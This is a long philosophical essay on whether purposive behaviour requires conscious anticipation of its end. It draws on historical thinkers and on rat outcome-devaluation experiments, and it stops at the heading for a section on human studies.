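# Does Acting for an End Require Consciously Anticipating It?

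## What it means to anticipate an end

Behaviour is purposive, or goal-directed, when it occurs for the sake of an end. A thirsty person, for example, walks to the kitchen tap in order to drink. A root that grows through dry soil towards a damp patch seems, from the outside, to do something similar. It ends up at water, and it would have grown another way if the water had been elsewhere. But the walker can say what she is doing. She has some idea of the drink before she reaches the tap, and that idea seems to be part of why she went. Few people would say that the root has an idea of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the root can grow for the sake of water if nothing in it foresees the water.

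A *pre-perception* is an idea or image of an end that is present before the subject reaches that end. When the subject is aware of it, it is *conscious anticipation*. Both are kinds of *prospective reference*, in which a present state is directed at something that has not yet happened, with or without the subject's awareness. Ends in general do not yet exist when they are being pursued. The drink does not exist while the walker crosses the kitchen, and it never will if the water is off, so it cannot cause the walk. Whatever explains the walk must already be present or have happened earlier, and the same is true of the root's growth.

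### Tendency and usefulness

A dropped stone always falls toward the ground, but nobody thinks it falls in order to get there. It has a tendency but no end. Observers are usually led to attribute an end by two features, persistence and plasticity. *Persistence* is continuing or renewing the effort when a disturbance keeps the end from coming about. *Plasticity* is reaching the same end by different routes or from different starting points. A walker goes around a chair in her way, whereas a stone that lands on a table stays there.

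The two marks are not enough by themselves. In *Lecture 10. Adaptiveness and Purposiveness*, the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson imagines an admirer of rivers who points out that a stream on its way to the sea sweeps some obstacles away, undermines others, floods over what it cannot get round and will even go underground. Thomson calls this fanciful and replies that a stream is not an individual and never has an alternative in anything it does. A determinist would say that the walker has no alternatives either, so this reply is weaker than it sounds. A better reason to exclude the river is that the sea plays no part in explaining its course. The water runs down the local slope at every bend. It would run just as readily into a closed desert basin, and that would not be a failure.

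By that standard, the root is more like the river than it first seemed, since it may respond only to there being more moisture on one side than on the other. But the root's turning, unlike the river's course, has a history of natural selection. Plants whose roots turned towards water were more likely to survive and leave seed. Reaching water is therefore the *selected function* of the turning, meaning the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait and which explains why the trait exists.

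Something can be useful for a task without having that task as its function. A heartbeat is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but hearts exist because they pump blood. Thomson sets aside the everyday remark that the purpose of an elephant's trunk is to be a hand, because it describes only a use. He wanted to reserve the word "purpose" for "intention, conative endeavour, anticipation of an end" ("conative" means having to do with striving). Grasping may well be a function the trunk was selected for, but it doesn't follow that any foresight was involved.

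### Four links between an act and its end

Four different things could connect what an organism or a machine does now with an end that lies ahead:

1. a history that shaped the behaviour, because similar behaviour led to that end before;
2. negative feedback, which is control in which the measured gap between the present state and a set value drives changes that reduce the gap;
3. an internal representation of the end, which is a state inside the system that stands for the end, guides behaviour towards it and can be mistaken;
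4. conscious anticipation.

History alone can fit a process to a future end. Many young birds break out of the shell with a hard "egg-tooth" at the tip of the bill, which usually drops off after a few days. Thomson reports that Franz Keibel examined the muscle that drives the blow in unhatched chicks and ducklings, and found it greatly enlarged for some time before hatching but unremarkable by the tenth day after. The muscle therefore grows before it is needed, and because each bird hatches only once, none can have learned the need from experience. Thomson says that development here proceeds as if it were working with a purpose. Ancestors with a stronger blow got out of the egg more often, which would be enough to explain the timing. Thomson himself denied that natural selection was as blind as Darwin made it sound, but the point holds either way. This sort of history can also occur within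 a single life, as it does in a habit.

Feedback responds to present conditions. When a warm-blooded animal begins to cool, it produces more heat, which brings it back towards its usual temperature. The response is driven by the difference between two present quantities, the animal's temperature and its set point. Nothing in the process has to represent the animal as it will be an hour later.

An internal representation stands for the end, and we can tell because it can be wrong. If the water company has cut off the supply, the walker still goes to the tap, because she is acting on an idea of the drink that is mistaken. Psychologists look for such a state in animals with an *outcome devaluation test*. They check whether an animal stops working for a result that has lost its value, before it has experienced its act producing the devalued result. An animal acting only from habit would keep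 working. If the animal stops, that is evidence that something inside it stands for the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the animal is aware of it.

The four items on the list run roughly from least to most like a human plan, but a later item can be present without the earlier ones. Someone who throws a dart foresees the bullseye but can correct nothing once the dart has left her hand. Thomson describes a man who collects stones for months to build a rockery that matches a picture in his head. It may be his first, in which case the picture guides the work rather than any past rockery. Conscious anticipation can also occur without guiding anything. In *A Manual of Psychology*, the British psychologist G. F. Stout (1919) uses the sentence "I am glad that it is going to rain". The speaker is thinking of the coming rain and has a feeling about it, but he need not do anything about it. Each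 of the four items therefore needs its own evidence, whether the case is a rat, a frog without a brain, a plant or a thermostat.

### Purposeful, purposive, purposelike

Thomson graded behaviour by how much foresight he thought an observer could safely infer. He reserved the word *purposeful* for actions in which the agent consciously anticipates the end. He called this conceptual purposefulness when the agent has a thought-out plan, and perceptual purposefulness when it has only a concrete picture with a desire attached, as with the rockery. He was willing to attribute perceptual purposefulness to a dog that hides a bone in a very unusual place.

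Thomson called behaviour *purposive* when a creature works as a whole towards a result that is not immediate, and nobody can tell how far it has the result in view. His example is a bird building a nest. The bird may never have laid an egg, its routine is sometimes rigid enough to spoil the work, and it occasionally makes odd mistakes. He also included ants and bees, which show "instinctive purposiveness", and the starfish, which shows "organic purposiveness". The starfish has no brain but can carry through a long and difficult struggle with a sea-urchin.

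Thomson uses *purposelike* to describe how a thing looks. He applies it to the smooth working of bodily organs and to an intricate machine with safety valves, but he is not strict about the term and also uses it of the starfish. He thought the idea of adaptation was sufficient for the organs. He held that a machine's purpose belongs to its maker, and that it is a mistake to say a torpedo is moved by purpose. His term "purposive" is therefore narrower than behaviour that occurs for the sake of an end, because it excludes every machine in advance. His reason does not quite justify that exclusion. It concerns where the torpedo's design came from, but whether a given torpedo also has feedback, or contains a state that stands for its target, depends on what is inside it.

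Thomson was more careful about evidence. Suppose a crofter clears stones from his field year after year and lays them in a line, then one day digs a trench beside it and starts to build a wall. He may have meant to build it from the start, or he may have thought of it only when the line had grown long. The stones would look the same either way. We can ask the crofter, but for animals Thomson relied on whether a series of acts makes sense without a purpose, and on how closely the animal resembles us in other respects, including its brain. The second ground is awkward because it favours the dog over the starfish before anyone has observed how either behaves.

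### Reference and what is still to come

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wanted a stricter vocabulary. *Lecture IV. Reference*, from lectures published in 1923, begins with two lines of Tennyson that mention an unnamed "him". A reader who is asked about the word says that it refers to Lancelot. Lloyd Morgan argues that there is reference only while the reader has both the word and the knight in mind. The two need not come to mind together, but memory has to hold the first until the second comes, or the second would have nothing to relate to.

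An obvious objection is that people constantly refer to things that are over or have not happened, as when someone attributes a man's approaching death to an overdose of strychnine. Lloyd Morgan answers that the speaker has in mind a scheme of events, which is present even though the death is not. On this view, the walker's idea of a drink is related to other things now in her mind, not to a future glass of water.

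People still ordinarily say that iron filings arrange themselves with reference to lines of magnetic force, or that a plant stem grows upwards with reference to gravity. Lloyd Morgan suggests the word "referable" for these cases. A mind that represented the connection between the filings and the magnet could refer one to the other, and such connections existed long before any mind did. He presents this as a proposal about words. Because it makes reference conscious by definition, it is not evidence that a plant lacks every kind of directedness towards an end. But it does block the bad inference from "the stem's growth has reference to gravity" to "the stem has gravity in mind".

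Several early psychologists argued, in various ways, that a present state can point ahead because it revives the past. George Henry Lewes, in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1879), wrote that feelings can revive without whatever first caused them, and that this makes pre-perception a factor in perception. He illustrated this with an experiment from the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. A person wearing prismatic spectacles that shift everything to the right reaches for an object, closing their eyes before their hand comes into view. The hand passes to the right of the object. After a little practice it lands correctly, even when the person cannot see it. So the reach depends on an expectation built up from earlier reaching, and the expectation can be wrong. Lewes calls it an "instinctive judgment", and nothing in the experiment requires the person to be aware of it. Later writers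 on attention used his word "pre-perception" for the image that someone holds ready while waiting for a faint sound or a half-hidden shape.

In *Emergent Evolution*, Lloyd Morgan describes how it feels to anticipate an event. When he sees the flash of a gunboat firing at sea, he feels the boom as coming before he hears it. He says this "comingness" is a quality of a present revival of past experience, and he treats it as the root of expectancy. The philosopher Samuel Alexander held that the expected event itself carries the mark of the future. Lloyd Morgan replied that the future "is not yet", so only something present can carry a mark. He admits that his evidence for the feeling is his own introspection. But his argument about where the mark belongs does not depend on introspection, and it applies equally to a representation that nobody feels.

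Lloyd Morgan (1930), in *Autobiography of C. Lloyd Morgan*, explains that he had for a time called any hint of what is coming "prospective reference", and that readers had misunderstood him. He later decided that the phrase had covered two different states, and he renamed the simpler one "fore-experience". A rabbit going for a carrot may have a foretaste of it, and this foretaste is part of the passing moment, at what William James had called its fringe of futurity. He reserved "prospective reference" for thinking of a later occasion, separated from the present by a gap and placed on a mental plan of time, such as an appointment at 10:30 tomorrow. He thought that only this second state should be called "teleological", meaning that it has an end in view. By his standard, most animals never act for an end in view, however intelligent their behaviour.

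Stout and Lloyd Morgan disagreed about how anticipation begins. As Lloyd Morgan reports the dispute, Stout held that even the most primitive mind takes what it senses to be incomplete and vaguely refers it to some source beyond, and that without such reference at the start, none could ever develop. Lloyd Morgan, using the example of a chick's first peck, argued that behaviour comes first, and that an animal happens on things without looking for them before it seeks to find them again. He cites Milicent Shinn's observation that a baby connects what it sees with what it touches only around the middle of the fourth month, when the sight of a thing begins to suggest what grasping it will bring. This observation fits both accounts, since Stout agreed that reference to particular objects develops through experience. They disagree about whether the vague reference is there at the outset, and it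 is hard to think of anything a newborn could do that would show whether it is.

### Two senses of "conscious"

The phrase "conscious anticipation" is ambiguous, as Lewes had already complained. One school, he wrote, held that having a sensation and being conscious of it are the same thing. Another accepted unconscious sensations, and held that being conscious of a state means attending to it and reflecting on it. Lewes preferred to avoid the word "conscious". He also refused to treat consciousness as the mark of the mental, since people often think without being conscious of their thinking, and often swallow or breathe consciously. Stout illustrates the difference between the two meanings with a man who feels angry but sincerely thinks that he is not.

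A related distinction bears most directly on ends. Consciousness can mean *felt experience*, how a state feels to the one who has it. It can also mean *availability for report and reasoning*, meaning that the subject can say what the state is about, draw conclusions from it and use it in deciding what to do next. The walker may have both. But suppose she is deep in conversation, drifts to the tap and fills a glass with no felt image of drinking. If a friend asks what she is doing, she answers at once that she is thirsty. The end was available to her, although she felt little or nothing of it beforehand. A baby's foretaste of milk, if babies have one, would be the opposite case, since the baby would feel it but could not report it. An observer can test for availability by asking, at least in creatures that talk, but has no comparable test for felt experience and has to reason from his own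 case. Anyone who says that an end must be consciously foreseen therefore has to account for the distracted walker, who plainly went to the tap for a drink.

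## The argument that an end must be consciously foreseen

The distracted walker suggests that people can act for an end with little awareness of it. But the opposite view rests on an argument, not just on a feeling that purposes belong to minds. It has five premises:

1. A purposive act happens because of its end.
2. When the act happens, its end does not yet exist.
3. What does not exist cannot cause anything, so something present must stand in for the end.
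4. Only an idea of the end can stand in for it.
5. An idea of an end is conscious.

If all five are true, every purposive act depends on someone's conscious idea of its end. A root that turns towards damp soil would not be growing for the sake of water unless some mind had a conscious idea of that end.

Premise 1 separates ends from lucky results. In Aristotle's example, a tripod falls and happens to land on its feet. It can then serve as a seat, but it did not fall in order to provide one. The walker's drink, in contrast, seems to belong in any explanation of her walk.

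Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. The British philosopher W. R. Sorley may seem to deny them in *Purpose*, one of his Gifford Lectures (a Scottish series on what reason can discover about God), when he argues that nobody can explain a purposive action without referring to the future. But he places that reference in the investigator's mind. A botanist explaining a plant's growth must have an idea of what the plant will become, though the plant itself may have no idea of it. The future itself does not act on the plant. Sorley adds that the end is "somehow present from the beginning", and "somehow" allows for more than one kind of stand-in.

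The argument relies most on premise 4, which is attractive because ideas are the one familiar thing that can be about what does not exist. The walker can think of a drink that she will never get. But premise 3 requires only that something present explain why the act leads where it does, and it is not obvious that this thing has to be about the end. A history of past success or a feedback mechanism might explain it instead. Whether premise 5 is true depends on whether "conscious" means felt or available for report. The argument also leaves open whose idea it has to be, and some of the best-known replies rely on this.

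### Ends without deliberation

Aristotle considered an objection to natural purposes that sounds modern. The objection is that rain falls because rising vapour cools and comes down again. Rain makes corn grow, but it does not fall for the sake of the corn, any more than it falls to spoil a crop on the threshing floor. Perhaps teeth likewise grow sharp in front and broad at the back by necessity, and animals whose parts happen to fit together survive while the others die out. The early Greek philosopher Empedocles had told a similar story about ox-like creatures with human faces.

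*Aristotle on the Analogy Between Action and Nature* (Granger, 2009) explains that Aristotle's most careful reply appeals to regularity. Good teeth appear always or for the most part, whereas chance would produce them only now and then, so they must come about for an end. This isn't convincing, because it works only if everything that doesn't happen by chance happens for an end. Aristotle mentions that frequent winter rain is no coincidence, and his opponents could answer that it is still not for anything. He also did not consider that regular benefits can arise through survival and inheritance. If animals with useful teeth survive and their young resemble them, useful teeth will become the rule.

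Aristotle's other argument is that it is absurd to deny a purpose merely because we cannot see the agent deliberating. Spiders and ants make things without inquiry or deliberation, so people wonder whether they have intelligence or some other faculty. Aristotle moves by gradual steps from these animals to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment. He writes that "art does not deliberate" either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, it would produce ships by nature. He compares nature to a doctor who treats himself.

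Aristotle's example of the craftsman shows that acting for an end does not require deliberation, but he also needs to show that it does not require an idea of the end. A shipwright with long practice may not deliberate about where the next plank goes, but he can still say that he is building a ship. The example of the imaginary wood does not settle whether such an idea is necessary either, since Aristotle only describes what we would see if the art could exist without a mind.

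Aristotle, however, could replace the idea with a thing's form, roughly the organisation that makes it the kind of thing it is. A human parent already has the form that the child will reach, so the form exists before the child does, and premise 3 is satisfied without foresight. Growth towards a form can also fail. Aristotle treats a deformed animal as a growth that missed its end, a mistake like a doctor's pouring out the wrong dose. He says natural things reach their completion by a continuous movement from a source inside them, unless something gets in the way. So the form that stands in for the end is already acting in the growing thing, and it need not be an idea.

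### An idea in another mind

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas agreed that nature acts for ends, but he did not think there could be ends without a mind. In *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act*, part of his *Summa*, he starts with an objection close to the five-premise argument: a man never acts for an end he does not know, and many things have no knowledge of ends, so it seems that only rational beings act for them.

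Aquinas replies that every agent acts for an end, because an agent that was not directed toward some particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. A human being directs himself to his end, while an arrow reaches its target because an archer directs it. Things without reason are like the arrow, and God's mind ultimately directs them. Aquinas includes animals among these things because, although they perceive what they are after, they do not understand it as an end. He also points out that a man who acts on someone else's orders need not know what the orders are for.

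He uses the same image in *That every Agent acts to some End*, where the target is the end of the arrow's path as well as the archer's end, and it makes no difference whether the thing that tends towards it has knowledge. In his Fifth Way, an argument for God's existence, he reasons from the arrow back to the archer. In the passage quoted in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* (Weigel, 2024), he argues that natural bodies that lack intelligence usually act so as to obtain what is best, and that they could not do this by chance, so something intelligent must direct them.

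Aquinas can therefore accept all five premises and still say that roots grow for the sake of water. But ends then become very common, because if any definite effect counts as an end, a falling stone has one too. A footnote to the English text of *That every Agent acts to some End* reasonably raises the question of what end a snowflake's path would have.

The arrow example also has a difficulty. If the archer died just after releasing the arrow, it would fly on as before. His idea explains why the arrow set off in that direction, but its speed and heading explain why it is still going there. Similarly, a divine plan might explain why there are roots that turn towards water, but a botanist would still have to find out what in the root makes it turn. The present state of the root that makes it turn need not be an idea, even if a mind arranged for it.

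### An idea that the animal is not aware of

The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann held that an animal acting on instinct has an idea of its purpose but is not aware of it. He defined instinct as action in pursuit of a purpose without conscious perception of the purpose, and he argued for unconscious ideas by ruling out other explanations. He rejected the explanation that instinct follows simply from the body's structure, because animals with similar bodies can behave differently. All spiders, he noted, have the same spinning apparatus, yet some weave regular webs, some irregular ones and some none. Rabbits burrow and hares do not, although both could.

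Alternatively, instinct might come from a fixed mechanism in the brain or mind. Von Hartmann thought that such a mechanism would produce the same behaviour every time, as a piano key always sounds the same note. But instinctive behaviour varies. When the naturalist François Huber prevented his bees from building downwards as usual, they built upwards and then sideways. A fixed mechanism would need a separate part for each such variation. Von Hartmann concluded that instinct is a "conscious willing of the means towards an unconsciously willed purpose". On this view, a bird consciously wants to sit on her eggs because she has an unconscious idea of the chicks.

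Von Hartmann's elimination of mechanical explanations is only as strong as his list of possible mechanisms. He noticed that small exotic birds sit very little on their eggs in a heated aviary, and he found it inconceivable that a mechanism could make a bird sit whenever the temperature fell below a certain level. But a household thermostat does much the same thing when it turns on a boiler in response to a drop in temperature. If an animal reaches the same result by varying means, that is good evidence against a fixed sequence of movements, but it doesn't show that the animal has an idea of the end, because other kinds of mechanism are possible.

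It is also unclear how far von Hartmann departs from premise 5. *Thinking the Unconscious* (2010), which dates the first edition of his *Philosophy of the Unconscious* to 1868, quotes a dictionary summary of his doctrine that describes the Unconscious as unconscious for us but "superconscious" in itself. If that summary is accurate, he attributes the awareness to something larger than the bird, and his position is closer to Aquinas's than it first appears.

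The English sociologist L. T. Hobhouse (1913), in *Development and Purpose*, offers a more modest case for unconscious ideas. For example, while he writes, he attends to the thought he wants to express, and that thought calls up the right words, mostly by a process he could not describe. In another example, a clock strikes, and he notices only the last two or three strokes but then realises that others came before them. Hobhouse compares consciousness to the area a swinging lamp lights up at one moment, and mind to the whole area it could light up. In this comparison, things outside the light still affect things inside it.

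This is a counterexample to premise 5 if the thought that guides a sentence keeps guiding it while the writer attends to something else. Hobhouse also has a criterion for calling the hidden process mental, since it can become conscious when attention shifts. Von Hartmann's bird gives us no similar evidence, because she never reports having had the chicks in mind all along. So the lamp analogy helps explain the distracted walker, who can say at once that she was thirsty, but it does little to explain a creature that may never have conscious ideas.

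### Feeling without foresight

The British psychologist and philosopher James Ward instead extended mind to every living thing. In *Biological Evolution*, a Gifford Lecture from the 1890s, he contrasts two ways of reasoning from the continuity of life. One starts with the simplest organisms, where mechanism seems to explain everything, and works up until mind looks superfluous. The other starts with human beings, who certainly act from needs and wants, and carries that explanation down as far as it will go. Ward preferred the second because it starts from what we know best. He was also impressed that inanimate matter runs down towards rest, while living things store energy and build.

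Reflexes are an obvious difficulty. We are usually unaware of them and cannot control them, and the philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that consciousness begins only where a response becomes too complex to be automatic. Ward replies that even a simple reflex depends on finely adjusted structures, which must have taken a long time to perfect. On Spencer's own theory, the clumsy early attempts should have been conscious. In our own lives, too, movements that once needed attention become automatic with practice. Sorley similarly thinks that instinct may preserve the results of countless experiments by distant ancestors.

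Plants are another difficulty. Ward answers that plants and animals both descend from single-celled creatures that could move and respond to stimuli. The ancestors of plants settled in one place, made their own food and lost most of their mobility. On this account, the living substance of plants is still essentially the same as that of animals.

Neither reply shows that plants feel anything. A shared ability to respond to stimuli is evidence of feeling only if responding requires feeling. The comparison with practised skills works only if descendants inherit the effects of their ancestors' efforts, and Ward knew that the biologist August Weismann denied this. Later research has mostly supported Weismann.

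The British philosopher Bernard Bosanquet raised a better objection a generation later, in his Gifford Lecture *The Teleology of Finite Consciousness*. Even if an ancestor's mind helped to shape a reflex, we still would not know what mind contributes to the reflex today. If an orchid has dim feelings, it could hardly have learned from them to attach its pollen to visiting insects with a kind of gum. Our minds are far better than an orchid's, and we still cannot learn how to swallow by reasoning.

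Ward might accept more of this than one would expect, because he does not think plants and simple animals foresee much. He requires feeling, and activity prompted by feeling. At twilight a hen goes to roost and a fox comes out to hunt, because the same light affects them differently. Ward says that creatures move on to new kinds of life as familiar pleasures fade and novelty attracts them, without any need for "a clear prevision of ends". The creature then acts from a present discomfort or pleasure rather than from an idea of the end. So even if he is right that all life is conscious, premise 4 fails, because purpose would require consciousness but not conscious anticipation.

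### Ends as the structure of a whole

Bosanquet thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, in treating an end as something that comes last. The word "end" can mean the point at which a process stops, or it can mean completeness. A meal stops when we are full, but a piece of music may satisfy us at any moment, not just when it reaches the final bar. He thinks completeness is the important sense, and that a purpose by itself shows only that some creature wants something. Things are "purposed because they are teleological", he writes, not the other way round. Unlike Lloyd Morgan, he calls a thing teleological even if nobody has its end in view.

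Bosanquet therefore answers the five premises by rejecting the picture in premise 2. If an end is the way the parts of a whole fit together, it need not lie in the future. A flower, for example, arises because common natural materials behave according to their own natures, in an environment that has selected among the results. Bosanquet concludes that "there is teleology below consciousness". No mind has added a plan to the flower from outside, but he also thinks it ridiculous to call it an accident.

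The natural reply is that bricks do not build themselves into a house; somebody who wants a house has to build it. Bosanquet answers in *Bodily Basis of Mind as a Whole of Content* that the builder can only combine forces and materials in ways that they allow. How thick a wall must be depends on the weight of the roof, whatever he would like. Even his want for a house depends on circumstances such as the weather and the needs of his body, and would change without them. The builder's advantage over a brick is that he can respond to many more conditions at once.

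All of this is true of builders, but it does not show that the idea is unnecessary. The same bricks and weather would allow many different houses, and the plan in the builder's head helps explain why this one went up. Bosanquet's examples of apparent ends also include the curl of a wave and the curve of a waterfall. If these count, so does Thomson's river, and we can no longer distinguish a root that fails to find water from a stream that dries up in the desert. Neither persistence nor plasticity is necessary for an end in Bosanquet's sense. He may have described something worth calling order or value, but it is not quite what premise 1 is about.

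Hobhouse has a more workable account of how a whole can explain a part. When we ask why something happens, he says, we are asking for its cause or its purpose. The purpose of a lever in a steam engine, for example, is to work a valve that lets steam into the cylinder. We can then ask how the engine is arranged and how the lever fits in with the rest. Or we can ask what the engine is for, which might be to pull a train, and whether that is worth doing. We can inspect the arrangement now, whereas the train journey may lie in the future. An engineer could work out what the lever does without knowing who built it. But fitting into an arrangement is not enough to give a part a purpose, since a worn part may also have a definite effect on the rest.

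### Purpose as a manner of speaking

Someone could also accept all five premises but deny that roots literally grow for the sake of water. Biologists often talk as if nature had aims, but perhaps this is only a convenient way of describing the results. Ward collects some evidence that they knew such language was not literal. Darwin warned his readers that he used "struggle for existence" in a "large and metaphorical sense". Alfred Russel Wallace, who also discovered natural selection, wrote to Darwin that its name was metaphorical, since nature does not so much choose special varieties as destroy the least favourable ones. Wallace preferred "survival of the fittest". Ward objects that "fittest" is no more literal, because fitness is itself an idea about ends, and without any appeal to ends we could say only that the most stable things last.

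Sorley thinks this leaves too much out. A living body maintains itself while its material is constantly replaced, and he claims that biologists, unlike chemists, cannot describe what it does without mentioning the result its activities serve.

However, we can give up the metaphor and keep the distinction that matters. We can describe a selected function without mentioning aims, and the description still distinguishes the root from the river and the heart's pumping from its noise. If someone accepts this but declines to call it purpose, the remaining disagreement is largely about a word. The disagreement becomes substantial again if she claims that nothing distinguishes the root from the river.

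### Sorley on unconscious purpose

Sorley thought that people who speak of unconscious purpose rarely ask what they mean. He did not deny the facts they point to. Hearts beat and food is digested without any idea of the result, and societies have built institutions that none of their members planned. But we know conscious purpose from our own experience, while we infer unconscious purpose and define it only by what it lacks. He distinguished three things unconscious purpose might be.

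It might be aimless striving, in which the movement comes from within but has no particular direction. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's "will" could include this, and so could the "vital impetus" that Henri Bergson saw behind evolution. Sorley says it would be absurd to call this purpose, and he is surely right, because such striving has no end that it could fail to reach.

It might be flight from discomfort, in which a creature finds its present condition unpleasant and moves at random until the condition changes. The creature is getting away from something definite without aiming at anything definite. Sorley argues that if such movements are useful more often than chance would predict, something outside the creature must be directing them. Natural selection could do this, because creatures whose reactions did not suit their surroundings would die. But he regards the result as basically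 mechanical, and so not a case of purpose.

It might also be a **selective impulse without an idea**, which seeks one end rather than another although no idea of that end exists in the organism or outside it. Sorley thinks only this one of the three deserves the name, but he finds it "hard to understand". Something must make the impulse take one direction. If the environment did, the process would be mechanical again. Calling the impulse self-preservation only restates the fact and doesn't explain growth, in which a living thing becomes something it has not been before. The body's structure can't explain the direction either, because Sorley believes that the life-force makes the structure and then works through it. We also can't infer the direction from the actual course of evolution, which results from life and environment together.

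Writers who held that will can be unconscious usually suggested that life tends towards consciousness. Sorley asks what could make something unconscious tend that way. If a little consciousness was there from the start, as Leibniz supposed, then the purpose was never wholly unconscious. If the environment favoured the lines of descent that became conscious, the explanation is again external. So unconscious purpose seems to reduce to either conscious purpose or mechanism.

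That dilemma is strong against a life-force that exists before any bodily structure and directs its growth, but weaker against an ordinary root. A root inherits a structure that can make it turn one way rather than another. This cause is inside the root, even though past environments helped determine which structures survived. Sorley treats "internal" and "shaped from outside" as alternatives, but the same structure can be both. He would call such a cause mechanical, but that counts against purpose only if mechanism and purpose exclude each other, which is part of what is in dispute.

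Sorley's own solution is that the universe as a whole has a conscious purpose. Natural selection needs living things to work on, so it cannot explain how life began. If purposive organisms came from inorganic matter, he thinks there is good reason to suppose that the process that produced them was also purposive. That process could not have been an impulse, since only living things have impulses, so we have to think of it as a mind. He does not claim to have proved this, and he admits that the many harmful and conflicting purposes in nature are a serious obstacle.

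Sorley is right that selection does not explain the first living things. But a purposive result need not have a purposive origin. Earlier in the same lecture, he remarks that a chemist could not have predicted how water behaves from knowledge of hydrogen and oxygen separately. A compound can do things its ingredients could not. He gives no reason why matter could not come to have ends in a similar way, except that nobody had yet explained how.

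### What each case can test

The eight cases bear on different premises. Experiments with rats can show whether an animal's behaviour depends on something like an idea of the result, and experiments with people can show whether such an idea has to be conscious. Together they test premises 4 and 5. Neural networks that represent a result before producing it also test premise 5, in systems we cannot assume are conscious.

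The most direct tests of premise 4 are cases where an idea of the end seems unlikely. One is the frog without a brain, which also matters to Ward because a frog that adjusts its movements might be said to feel. Instincts test whether a history of natural selection can take the place of an idea. Plants that turn before sunrise also illustrate premise 3, since the coming sunrise cannot cause them to turn. Embryos that repair their own development raise the question of whether anything in the tissue represents the finished body. Thermostats and target-seeking machines use feedback instead of an idea, and they test the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's requirement that a purposive agent expect the result.

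Premise 1 is the issue when people ask whether an artificial agent has a goal. The agent may repeatedly reach the same result, but we would still need to know whether it acts because of that result.

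## Rats and people: testing whether an expected result guides action

A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever soon learns to press steadily. The rat appears to press in order to get the food, and two kinds of learning could explain this. It may have learned to represent the food as the result of pressing. Or the food may simply have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the sight triggers the movement without any representation of the food. Psychologists call the second a habit. As long as the food stays good, a rat with a habit behaves the same way as a rat that expects food.

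### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two possibilities by spoiling the food while the rats were away from the lever. Their outcome devaluation test had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which arrived whether they pressed or not.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until they avoided that food. For the experimental group it was the food they had pressed for. For the control group it was the free food.
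3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

In the third stage the experimental group pressed less than the control group. The experimental rats had never received food they disliked for pressing the lever, so direct experience can't have put them off. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because the controls had also been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversion was comparably strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result in two versions of the experiment, one with the two foods on separate days and one with the foods alternating within each session.

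The rats must get no food in the third stage. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed about as much as other rats when pressing produced nothing. Once pressing produced pellets again, the averse rats pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the second test would have mistaken a habit for an expectation, because the rats were learning during that test that pressing now had an unpleasant result.

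A later version of the test uses two actions and two foods. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for different foods and then ate their fill of one food. For the next five minutes, neither lever produced anything. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, whether or not they had been exposed to cocaine. If satiety had no effect on their choice, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Sluggishness after a meal would not explain the difference, since it should slow pressing on both levers.

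### When pressing becomes a habit

With enough training, rats may go on pressing for food they would no longer eat. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 1982 study by Adams that found this and a 2002 study that suggests otherwise, so extended training may not always have this effect. Habits also seem to form more readily when food becomes available at unpredictable intervals, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when more presses reliably bring more food.

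An animal may keep pressing the lever because the experimenters failed to put it off the food. One way to check is to see whether it visits the food tray less. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever as much as the others but visited the tray less, so the food had lost its value for them even though they kept pressing. The same problem arises in experiments on people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when experimenters reduce the value of a result too weakly, they can wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits.

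The habitual rat is a problem for premise 4, which says that only an idea of the end can stand in for the end itself. The food helps explain why the rat presses, since the rat would never have learned to press without food. But a history of success, rather than an idea, now connects the pressing with food. Psychologists would say the rat is no longer pressing for the sake of food, because they generally reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that depends on the expected result. That is narrower than using the word for any behaviour that occurs for the sake of an end. The experiment shows that two rats can do the same thing for different reasons, but it doesn't settle which use of the word is better.

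### Making the act irrelevant

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a second test, in which an animal learns to press for food and the experimenter then starts delivering the food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as ever, but the animal presses less, apparently because it has noticed that pressing no longer makes a difference.

We usually explain what a person did by mentioning a desire and a belief. The walker goes to the tap because she wants a drink and believes that the tap will supply one. Devaluation changes something like the desire, and the second test changes something like the belief. Performance on the two tests can differ. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given the drug MK-801 still responded to a change in the food's value, but seemed to respond less well to a change in what pressing achieved. Perhaps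 a place or an object associated with food attracts the animal, and attracts it less when the food loses its value. A rat might then press less without representing what pressing does. Passing the devaluation test alone is therefore weaker evidence than passing both.

An animal that passes both represents the end internally in a fairly demanding sense, and this representation can be wrong. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a food that was new to them, then tested them when they were hungry, again without giving any food. Hunger made no detectable difference to how much they pressed unless they had previously tried the food while hungry, in which case they pressed more. A hungry rat without this experience was relying on an out-of-date value for the food.

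Dickinson and Balleine concluded that hunger does not directly set the value an animal places on a particular food. The animal has to learn that value by eating the food while hungry and registering its own reaction. Perhaps the food tastes especially good to a hungry rat, and the rat uses that feeling to set the value it later acts on. But the experiments show only that the rat needs contact with the food, not that the contact has to feel like anything. A system could in principle record how vigorously it swallowed and use that instead. Even if the rat consciously tastes the food, it does so before the test begins, which doesn't show that it consciously anticipates the food during the test.

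### Asking people

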